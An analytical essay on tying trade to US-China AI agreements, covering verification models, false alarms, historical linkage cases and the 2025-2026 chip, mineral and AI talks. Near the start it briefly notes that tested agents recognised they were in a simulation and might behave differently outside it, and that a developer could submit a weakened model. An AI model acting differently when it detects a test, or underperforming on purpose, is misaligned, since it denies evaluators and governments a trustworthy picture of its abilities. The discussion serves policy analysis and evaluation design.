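Two governments can use a shared test to learn how a particular model behaves under particular conditions, but not whether the developer is training a stronger model elsewhere. The models in the first two exercises all had published weights, so the institutes never had to ask a developer for a secret one.

Even for the model under test, a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of what the model can do than a high score, because the model may have had poor instructions or its developer may have submitted a weakened version. Some agents in the third exercise also recognised that they were in a simulation, so an agent might behave differently outside it.

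Differences in method could also cause disputes. If an agreement had banned models that scored above 80 on the reading test, the British and Singaporean institutes would have cleared Llama and the American one would have reported a breach. Governments would have to settle the details of a test before using it to enforce an agreement. The network has been doing this sort of work, and in 2026 it completed its first guide to good practice.

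Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software. They judge research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols particularly suitable for such joint work. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together to test ways of verifying nuclear limits, which helped later arms control talks.

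Tests of whether a model can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are more delicate because the tests can contain sensitive information. UK AISI describes a Canadian proposal that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous data and effective ways of breaking a model's safeguards. Rival governments could similarly agree on how to run a test while each wrote its own secret questions. Each would then have to take the other's results partly on trust.

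### False alarms

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can miss a breach but never sees one that did not happen. Real evidence on AI would also produce false alarms about states that were complying. A state might build a large data centre for commercial use, and its rival might be convinced that it was racing.

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied this problem among firms in 1984. In their model, firms agree to limit their output, but each sees only the market price, which falls if a rival secretly sells more or if customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore start a price war of fixed length whenever the price drops below a certain level. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms. They cannot give up the price wars, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

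Linkage makes each such mistake more damaging. Suppose states detect every real breach, but there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of a false alarm about AI, and any alarm permanently ends cooperation on both AI and trade. Counting the current year, the linked agreements are then worth 25 to each state, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms. The trade agreement alone would be worth 20, so linkage is still worthwhile. But if the chance of a false alarm is above 12.5 per cent a year, the states do better to give up the AI agreement and protect trade.

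A temporary breakdown does less damage. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a five-year breakdown still deters a breach and raises the value of the linked agreements from 25 to 26.4. Four years would be enough if there were no false alarms, but the risk of being punished anyway reduces what a state gains by complying. Governments could also ask for an explanation before they punish, perhaps through the channel for AI incidents that, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026.

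The economist Hitoshi Matsushima reached a more hopeful conclusion about linkage in 2001. He showed that two firms that meet in enough markets can come close to full cooperation despite noisy evidence, if they are patient enough that they would cooperate with perfect evidence. Each market supplies a separate signal, and with many signals the errors tend to average out.

Suppose two states link 20 issues. On each issue, a complying state has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm in a given year, and a cheating state has a 50 per cent chance. If a single alarm ended all cooperation, two complying states would be very unlikely to get through a year, because each would have an 88 per cent chance of setting off at least one. If punishment required six alarms in a year, a complying state would have about a 1 per cent chance of being punished, and a state that cheated on every issue would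 have about a 98 per cent chance.

But a state that races on AI need not cheat on the other 19 issues. Cheating on AI alone raises its chance of setting off six alarms from about 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. This counting rule is much simpler than Matsushima's analysis, but it points to an important difference between his result, which concerns firms in many comparable markets, and the case of AI, which may be worth more to a state than all the other issues together.

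Averaging would help more if all the signals concerned AI. Chip deliveries, electricity use, test results and staff interviews might each look somewhat suspicious during a secret race, and 20 such indicators could together give a reliable picture if their errors were largely independent. Having many indicators would offer little protection if one forged document changed how analysts read all of them.

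### Will the other side carry out the punishment?

A government that is certain of a breach may still hesitate to punish it. In the example, the punishing state also loses 4 a year by ending trade cooperation, and much of that loss falls on particular companies. A chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers has a strong reason to lobby for an exception. The benefit of deterring some future breach is less certain, and no company gains enough from it to lobby as hard for punishment.

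Both governments would also be tempted to renegotiate, as Limão acknowledged. In work published in 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin looked for punishments that could survive renegotiation. One solution is to make the wronged state better off during the punishment than if it forgave the offender. With the payoffs in the first section's table, the offender could hold back for a year while the wronged state pressed ahead. The wronged state would get 5 instead of 3, so it would not want to end the punishment early. The offender would accept 0 for that year because it would get 3 a year afterwards.

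Punishing a breach by pressing ahead on AI would be dangerous, but the wronged state could instead raise tariffs while the offender kept its own market open. The offender would agree to this only if it still needed future cooperation, which it might not if the breach had given it a decisive advantage.

Changes of government also weaken the threat of a long punishment. A breaching state would lose only 8.6 from two years without cooperation on either issue, compared with 24 if the breakdown were permanent. If Beijing sees more than about a 72 per cent chance that a new president will restore cooperation after two years, its expected loss no longer exceeds a gain of 13 from a breach. Washington's repeated changes to its chip rules under Biden and Trump give Beijing some reason to expect a reversal.

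Washington also depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan to cut off chips and the machines that make them. Those governments would have to accept lost sales to punish a breach of an agreement they might not have signed. They might also act slowly. The United States tightened its controls in October 2022, but Japan's new restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September.

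The number of allies Washington needs depends on the product. The Dutch government alone can stop sales of EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor. Both Dutch and Japanese companies make older chipmaking machines, so if only one country stopped selling them, China could turn to the other. If each government independently had an 80 per cent chance of stopping sales, there would be a 64 per cent chance that both would. American law can restrict some foreign products made with American technology, but using it against allies could start another dispute. Washington's threat would be more believable if it and its allies agreed beforehand on what each would do after a breach.

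### Punishment inside the AI race

A state can also respond within AI itself, without involving trade. The simplest response is to start racing again, which adds to the danger for both sides. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would instead sabotage the project, fearing domination if it succeeded and a shared disaster if its developers lost control. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

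Unlike a trade penalty, which adds to a state's losses after a breach, sabotage reduces its gains. When AI offered a single prize, the threat of losing trade could deter a breach only if the prize was worth 13 or less. That limit would rise to 26 if sabotage had an even chance of stopping the project before it succeeded, and to 130 if the chance were 90 per cent. Sabotage would also come before the winner was strong enough to escape punishment. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably be more willing to carry out sabotage than to keep up a long trade war.

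Sabotage requires better information than a tariff does. The rival has to know that the project exists, where it is and roughly how close it is to success. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent to help keep deterrence stable. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here, because information that shows a data centre to be harmless may also help an attacker disable it. A state that feared an attack might hide its chips or spread them over many sites, which would make its compliance harder to check.

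Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make clear how they would escalate, and to build AI data centres far from cities. These measures might reduce the risk of an attack leading to war, but a false alarm could still be disastrous. A government can lift a mistaken tariff within weeks, but it cannot quickly replace a data centre it has destroyed, and the country that owned it might retaliate. Trade penalties are better suited to small breaches and uncertain evidence, where few governments would believe a threat of sabotage anyway.

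## How linkage has worked between states before AI

Long before AI, governments tied trade to arms control, emigration, nuclear weapons and pollution. Sometimes the economic incentive was enough to change a state's behaviour. At other times the link failed, and in one case its failure also ended years of restraint.

### Détente and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger took office in 1969 believing that the Soviet Union wanted both trade and limits on nuclear weapons. They planned to tie progress on each to Soviet conduct elsewhere, especially over Vietnam, and called this policy linkage. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement, SALT I, that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. That summer American companies sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain, which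 the White House hoped would make Moscow more dependent on American farms. In October the two governments signed a trade agreement under which the United States would charge the same tariffs on Soviet goods as on goods from most other countries (most-favoured-nation status), and the Soviet Union would repay debts from the Second World War.

Nixon could not cut the tariffs without Congress. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed withholding the cut from communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union had just imposed a tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews. According to the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders first offered exemptions from the tax and then put it aside as the trade bill neared passage. About 35,000 Jews left in 1973. For a while, the prospect of losing a trade benefit changed Soviet policy on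 a matter that had little to do with military security.

Kissinger now had to bargain with Jackson as well as with Moscow, and he was not used to dealing with Congress, according to the State Department's published history of the period. In October 1974 he and Jackson settled on an informal arrangement based on what Kissinger described as Soviet assurances about emigration. The Soviet Union would get the lower tariffs for an 18-month trial period. Jackson said President Gerald Ford had promised to end the lower tariffs early if Moscow fell short of the assurances, the Jewish news agency JTA reported in *State Department Says Kissinger Stands by His Letter to Jackson*.

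The arrangement collapsed within three months. Jackson celebrated it publicly and spoke of 60,000 emigrants a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected this reading of the Soviet position in a private letter to Kissinger, which Moscow published in December. Meanwhile, Senator Adlai Stevenson III persuaded Congress to limit American government credits to the Soviet Union. The limit was $300 million over four years unless Congress approved more, according to JTA's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade*. On 14 January 1975, Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the trade agreement into force.

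People immediately disagreed about why the Soviet Union had repudiated the trade pact. In a letter covered in JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due to Jackson Amendment in Trade Law*, a group of Soviet Jews blamed the credit limit. They supported Jackson's campaign, so they had a motive to shift blame away from his amendment, but their explanation is plausible. The Soviet Union exported few goods that would have benefited from lower tariffs, and it badly wanted credit to buy Western machinery. Between 1972 and 1975, Congress had added a public demand about Soviet domestic policy and removed much of the reward. In Sebenius's terms, the new issue had destroyed the zone of possible agreement.

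The effect on emigration is harder to judge. The number of Jews leaving fell to about 13,000 in 1975, but it had started to fall in 1974, before Moscow rejected the agreement. It then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, although Soviet goods still faced the higher tariffs. Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until 2012, long after Russians had become free to leave. Another government considering a concession might reasonably doubt that complying would lead Congress to lift a penalty.

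Arms control continued separately. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a second treaty, SALT II, at Vladivostok in November 1974, while the trade bill was in trouble. Neither government left the 1972 arms agreements when the trade agreement failed. Each had its own reasons to limit an expensive competition in missiles and could count the other's launchers by satellite. Trade may have helped create the atmosphere for the 1972 summit, but the survival of the arms agreements evidently did not depend on it.

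### Fuel oil and reactors for a plutonium freeze

In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after international inspectors asked to see sites it wanted to keep closed. The United States threatened sanctions for more than a year, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999), a study of economic rewards in foreign policy, reports that the American commander in Korea expected a war to cost more than $1 trillion and kill 80,000 to 100,000 American soldiers. In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework instead.

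North Korea promised to stop its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. In return, an international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two reactors less suited to making weapons material. Until the first reactor was ready, the United States would arrange fuel oil deliveries to replace the energy North Korea gave up. Under the text of the *Agreed Framework* in the PA-X Peace Agreements Database, these were to reach 500,000 tons a year. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, also lists American promises to reduce trade barriers and not to threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons.

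| | Promise | Result by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| **North Korea: plutonium** | Freeze the reactors and reprocessing plant, then dismantle them | Frozen for eight years under inspection, never dismantled |
| **North Korea: past activity** | Full inspections before key reactor parts arrived | Not carried out |
| **United States: fuel oil** | 500,000 tons a year | Largely delivered, often late |
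| **Consortium: reactors** | Two reactors, the first due around 2003 | Years behind schedule, neither finished |
| **United States: trade and diplomacy** | Fewer trade barriers, liaison offices | Some sanctions eased in 2000, no offices opened |

The package was worth about $5 billion. Drezner calculates that, spread over eight years, it equalled 2.8 per cent of North Korea's yearly output. Even critics of the deal accepted that North Korea kept its central promise at first. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement*, a review after six months, said Pyongyang had frozen its nuclear programme but was refusing to let South Korea take part in the reactor project, despite its earlier agreement to do so.

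Oil for the freeze was a workable exchange because inspectors could see that the plants were idle, and either side could answer a breach quickly by stopping the next shipment or restarting the reactor. But the other half of the bargain required both sides to wait years, North Korea for the promised reactors and the United States for the inspections that would show how much plutonium North Korea had already made. By 1999, Drezner writes, the United States had held back some oil and refused to lift trade barriers, and North Korea had threatened to restart the programme.

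In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on a second route to the bomb, through enriched uranium. GKToday's *Agreed Framework*, an Indian reference page, lists this accusation, the delayed reactors and the late oil among the strains on the deal. The consortium stopped the oil that November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

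The penalty for suspected cheating on uranium therefore ended the freeze on plutonium, which inspectors had been able to verify. Critics of the agreement could reply that paying for a freeze made little sense if North Korea was building another programme in secret. Still, the freeze had a lasting effect. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors it was building at the time of the agreement. The economic reward delayed and reduced the plutonium programme, but it did not persuade the government to give up the option of building a bomb.

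### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and aerosols. Its members also had to stop trading in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Duncan Brack's study *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade rules helped significantly to attract members and limit damage to the ozone layer.

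The economist Scott Barrett explains why countries believed the threat to cut off trade. A government that cuts off trade usually hurts its own companies. But if a member kept buying CFCs from outsiders, factories could move abroad and undo the member's cuts. Banning those imports protected both the ozone layer and the members' remaining producers, so members had good reason to carry out the threat even if it persuaded no outsiders to join.

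The threat of lost trade also grew stronger as more countries joined the Montreal Protocol. In a hypothetical example, a country saves 4 a year by staying outside a treaty but loses 0.1 for each member it cannot trade with. When the treaty has 20 members, the country would lose only 2, so it stays out. At 60 members it would lose 6, so it joins. Once membership passes 40, every country in the same position wants to join. The protocol helped to get past this sort of threshold by taking effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

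Trade limits were only one reason to join the ozone agreement. Rich countries had reason to protect the ozone layer anyway, because the expected harm from skin cancer was large and the cuts were fairly cheap. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* also emphasises a fund that helped poorer countries switch chemicals, and the American companies that were already patenting substitutes and stood to gain from a worldwide ban.

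The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were better at bringing countries in than at making every member comply. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting substances, the other members limited its exports of them and funded the closure of the factories that made them. Scientists later traced an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC partly to eastern China, although China had been a member for decades.

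Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which put all sectors and several gases into one agreement. He argues that such an agreement can be enforced only as well as the part that is hardest to enforce. Governments can ban trade in a short list of chemicals, but almost every product involves some greenhouse gas emissions. A similar ban would therefore disrupt most trade, and few countries would expect others to impose it.

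### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Testing whether linkage helps governments reach agreement requires data on negotiations that failed as well as those that produced treaties. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on failed European alliance negotiations and combined them with an existing database of alliances, creating a sample that covers 1860 to 1945. Poast used matching to compare negotiations that were similar in other measured respects but differed in whether anyone had offered a trade deal as part of the alliance.

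Poast estimates that offering trade raised the chance of agreement in alliance negotiations by 36 percentage points, for example from 40 to 76 per cent. Matching cannot rule out every other explanation, because a government that offers trade may want the alliance more in ways that historians' records do not capture.

The result also depends on the period. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found no positive effect for 1815 to 1859. One possible reason is that governments had less to offer each other before 1860, when Britain and France signed a trade treaty and such treaties began to spread quickly through Europe.

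Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examines whether linkage helps states keep their alliance promises after signing them. The paper studies buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought or are still fighting. Poast treats them as a hard case because defending such a state is dangerous and allies are tempted to abandon it. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with other alliances, and outsiders attacked them less. Trade may have given allies more to lose by breaking their word, or countries may have written trade into alliances with the buffer states they already cared most about defending.

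### Farm trade and the lobbies at home

Linkage can also change which companies put pressure on a government. Farmers in Japan and the European Union have long opposed cuts in farm protection, and in talks about food alone few other groups have a reason to oppose them. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the EU between 1970 and 1999 and found that both were more likely to open their farm markets when an institution tied agriculture to industrial goods in the same negotiation.

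*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001) argued that a broader negotiation brings new lobbies into the debate. A Japanese car company may not care about rice, but it will press its government to accept rice imports if refusing them could block a deal on cars. Under the Uruguay Round's package deal, Japan ended its near-total ban on imported rice.

The formal rules made the link believable because they made it hard for a government to take the industrial concessions and leave farming out. Kissinger had no such rules when Congress rewrote his bargain with Moscow. But in Davis's cases, friendly governments exchanged one economic benefit for another, so a minister who opened the rice market might lose votes but would not leave the country open to attack.

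### How often sanctions work

Economic sanctions provide the largest body of evidence on whether governments will give up political aims to avoid economic harm. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 episodes. Most of the controversy is about the second edition, which counted 40 of 115 episodes between 1914 and 1990, about a third, as successes.

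They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partly successful outcome with a modest contribution from sanctions was enough. The success rate was 52 per cent when the aim was to destabilise a government, 33 per cent for modest policy changes, and 20 per cent for weakening a country's military potential.

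Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, which would put the success rate below 5 per cent. He judged that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the other cases, and that in eight the target had made no meaningful concession. Six more were ordinary trade disputes, and the evidence in the last three was unclear. Three of the five cases he accepted concerned trivial issues, according to Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. In one of these, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

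The two counts differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions achieve political goals by themselves, so he gave them no credit when military force was a more convincing explanation, while Hufbauer and colleagues gave them credit for contributing. The choice matters in cases such as the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France abandoned their invasion of Egypt. Pape attributes the retreat to a Soviet nuclear threat, while *Serious About Sanctions* lists it as a success for American financial pressure. Pape seems too confident in his explanation, because Britain was quickly losing its currency reserves and needed American help.

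Pape also reviewed only the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues had counted as successes, so his corrections could lower the success rate but not raise it. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended the original study, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Even by the original study's count, sanctions failed about two-thirds of the time.

Both counts may miss many of the cases in which economic pressure worked best. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to give in as soon as it hears the threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successes should therefore come before anyone imposes sanctions. A sample of mostly imposed sanctions overrepresents governments that had already decided to resist.

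### Why rivals concede least

The damage that sanctions do is a poor predictor of what they achieve. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) opens with the example of Iraq, which lost about half its national output after invading Kuwait in 1990 but stayed there until a military coalition drove it out. A year after the invasion, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over its building of settlements in the occupied territories. Israel's government refused to stop building and lost the next election, and its successor agreed to freeze new settlements.

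Drezner attributes the difference to how much future conflict the two sides expect. A government facing a rival worries that a concession will weaken it in the next dispute or encourage the rival to demand more, whereas with an ally it can concentrate on what it would lose now. Rivals therefore threaten each other readily but are reluctant to give way.

| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
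|---|---|---|
| **Target would lose much more than the sender** | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| **Both would lose similar amounts** | No threat | Minor concessions |

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, tested these predictions statistically and found strong support for them. They are compatible with the theory of repeated games, in which a long future makes cooperation easier, because that theory relies on players expecting to gain from later cooperation. Two rivals may instead expect to spend much of a long future in disputes where each will use the other's earlier concessions against it.

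South and North Korea responded differently to economic pressure over their nuclear programmes, though the comparison is rough. In 1975 the United States learned that South Korea was trying to build nuclear weapons and threatened to block loans and loan guarantees worth about 3.4 per cent of the country's national output. Within months Seoul cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Drezner estimates that sanctions in 1994 would have cost North Korea between 3.6 and almost 7 per cent of its output, but it refused to give in. North Korean officials feared that inspectors would learn about the country's defences and that the first demand would lead to others.

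However, South Korea had more at stake than loans. The American ambassador asked a senior official whether Seoul was ready to endanger its whole partnership with the United States, including security ties. North Korea had no American protection to lose. The comparison supports Drezner's account of why rivals resist, but it is weaker evidence of how much an ally will concede for money alone.

Rewards raise a related difficulty, because a rival may gladly accept one but the state offering it hesitates to strengthen a rival, and tends to make an offer only after threats have failed. Drezner analysed 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to influence other governments by offering aid or threatening to cut it. The United States chose an offer in 59 per cent of cases involving democracies and 27 per cent of the others. Its offers failed in four of 30 cases with democracies and 13 of 38 with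 other governments. Drezner thinks democracies find it easier to make promises that others believe. Still, about two-thirds of the offers to non-democratic governments succeeded, so rewards can also work with authoritarian states.

### Which links held, and how much the cases can tell

When linkage worked, the government under pressure could usually make the concession without exposing itself to the country applying the pressure. The Soviet Union could drop an exit tax and Japan could import rice without becoming easier to attack, and South Korea could cancel a plutonium plant because it had an alliance with the United States. North Korea accepted a freeze that it could reverse, but it never let inspectors settle what it had done in the past, a concession that would have been much harder to take back.

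Linkage also worked better when governments had settled in advance who would deliver the reward or impose the penalty. The Montreal Protocol's members wrote their trade ban into the treaty, so no parliament had to decide on a new penalty for each outsider. Nixon, by contrast, promised tariff cuts that only Congress could grant. Bill Clinton's party lost control of Congress less than three weeks after the Agreed Framework, and many in the new majority disliked the deal.

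These cases cannot show which condition matters most, because the clearest success had nearly all of them. The Montreal Protocol had a cheap solution, companies that wanted it, money for poorer countries and a penalty its members were willing to impose. It is well known because it worked so well, and the embargo on Iraq is well known because it failed so visibly. A researcher who started from well-known cases could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how well linkage works.

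Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it, because governments choose when to try linkage. The data will exaggerate linkage's effect if governments offer trade mostly where a deal is already likely, as Poast's negotiators may have done, and understate it if they turn to rewards only after every threat has failed, as Washington did with North Korea.

The samples also contain few contests between equals. Poast studied countries seeking an alliance, Davis studied trading partners on good terms, and most sanctions episodes involve a strong country pressing a much weaker one. Détente is the only case here in which two nuclear superpowers tried to use trade to support arms restraint, and their arms agreements outlasted the trade deal by years.

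## Chips, minerals and AI talks between the United States and China, 2025–2026

Since early 2025 the United States and China have bargained almost continuously over chips, minerals and tariffs. In May 2026 they also agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. The two sets of talks have often progressed in the same week, and the same officials have sometimes handled both, but this does not mean that one depends on the other. The evidence for a link is good only when both governments write two measures into one deal, or when officials say that one is a condition of the other.

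### Tariffs, magnets and the H20 chip

President Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods several times from February 2025. On 2 April he announced another large increase. Two days later China matched it and began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. By mid-April the new American tariffs had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. That month Washington also stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls.

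In May 2025 negotiators meeting in Geneva cut the new American tariffs to 30 per cent and the new Chinese tariffs to 10 per cent for 90 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) called their joint statement the first on trade in many years. In August the White House extended the American tariff suspension until 10 November.

Minerals and chip technology soon became part of the same bargain. After the Geneva talks, American officials complained that China was still holding back rare earth licences, and Washington restricted exports of chip design software and some aircraft parts. In London in June, China agreed to approve the licences and the United States agreed to lift those restrictions. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal on magnets.

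The threat to withhold minerals therefore worked quickly, but it gave China more computing power, which is the opposite of restraint on AI. Beijing then discouraged its own companies from buying the H20, and its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip.

### The Busan truce

The truce nearly collapsed that autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced its broadest mineral controls so far, which added five rare earths to the controlled list and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long applied similar controls to foreign-made chips. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

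Negotiators settled the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, the United States delayed its new blacklist rule until 10 November 2026 and suspended measures against Chinese shipbuilding. V. Alexander, a customs broker, told its clients that the United States also halved a 20 per cent fentanyl-related tariff and kept a second tariff at 10 per cent. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans. In November it also suspended a 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

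This deal is the clearest case of linkage in the two years. Each government gave up a new export control in return for the other doing the same, and either could restore its control if the deal collapsed. The arrangement resembled a trigger strategy with a yearly review. It did not limit either country's development of AI, and Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced line of chips.

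### An offer of chips that Beijing limited

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. He said Xi had responded well, but announced no Chinese concession in return.

Beijing was slow to accept, and Chinese companies had still bought none of the licensed chips by mid-May 2026. As he left Beijing that month, Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and because "they want to develop their own", according to Fudan University. Chinese regulators later approved some deliveries, but kept most of the licensed chips out of the mainland.

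Beijing valued permission to buy the H200, an older chip, less than its shortage of computing power would suggest, whether it was avoiding dependence, protecting its own chipmakers or holding out for a better offer. American negotiators who had planned to trade H200 sales for a safety limit on AI training would therefore have had little to offer.

### The May summit in Beijing

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. It produced plans for two permanent bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that the leaders also agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

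Alarm about new models seems to have done more than trade to bring about the AI talks. Before the summit, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quoted an American official who wanted to use the leaders' meeting to "open up a conversation" and establish a channel of communication on AI. The article connected this to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that people in industry and government considered an unprecedented cyberweapon. Either country could suffer if such a model failed or criminals obtained it, so both had a reason to talk apart from trade in soybeans or magnets.

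The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion" between the two governments, and Trump at first said the subject had not come up. If these accounts are accurate, the dialogue was not offered in exchange for access to chips. The two governments could have discussed chips more in private than either man said.

Both governments also had work to do at home before they could negotiate much. In the United States, several agencies know something about advanced models, but none is clearly responsible for testing them, approving their release or negotiating about them with China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order in June 2026 began a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but developers take part voluntarily. Washington's new use of export controls on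 leading American models gave it another way to pressure China, or something else to bargain over, though neither government publicly linked the controls to the dialogue.

### Two accounts of the September summit

In September American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during a round of trade talks in New York. Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump formally established the dialogue. The two governments published separate lists of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the main points of the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

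| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **New channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Tariffs** | Better treatment for $30 billion of nonsensitive goods in each direction | A $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction |
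| **Minerals** | Both to work on American shortages so that shipments return to "appropriate levels" | No mention |
| **Coal** | China to import at least 10 million tonnes a year in 2027 and 2028 | No mention |

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese sentences on AI, which are almost identical. The American one uses "super intelligence", which is the name Trump prefers for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The American wording therefore does not commit the two countries to discuss machines that surpass humans.

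On trade, each government stressed what it wanted. The White House mentioned minerals and coal. Beijing left out both but recorded the extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes (the truce). The two governments also slightly changed how they described the relationship. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) had based it on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, both governments put "respect" first, a word Chinese diplomats have long favoured.

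Neither text makes the AI talks conditional on trade, or trade conditional on the AI talks. The Chinese list covers trade in its fifth point, cooperation against drugs in its sixth and AI in its seventh, and it does not mention chips. The two sides had grouped these subjects together for one visit, which may have made each easier to announce. But a government that later broke its promise on tariffs would not have broken any stated condition of the AI dialogue.

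The AI promises were modest. Neither government agreed to delay a model, limit a training run or admit inspectors. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) concluded that the meeting left technology competition and Taiwan unresolved.

### November: talks, chip curbs and a threat

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 mineral controls for two months, as part of what AsiaOne called a broader suspension of tariffs and countermeasures. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that both governments had formalised the extension. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the AI dialogue had begun. The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video.

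The Nvidia scandal that followed centred on a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced chips to China. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad.

The rule applies to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power used in export law. That is roughly 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre above that threshold. The rule also requires licences for most shipments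 of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The rule put some Chinese companies in a difficult position, because Beijing had told them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland and Washington was now restricting the data centres where they might put them. However, data centres that already served Chinese customers had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. This gave both governments time to bargain over the rule before it cut off existing services, whether or not Washington intended it to.

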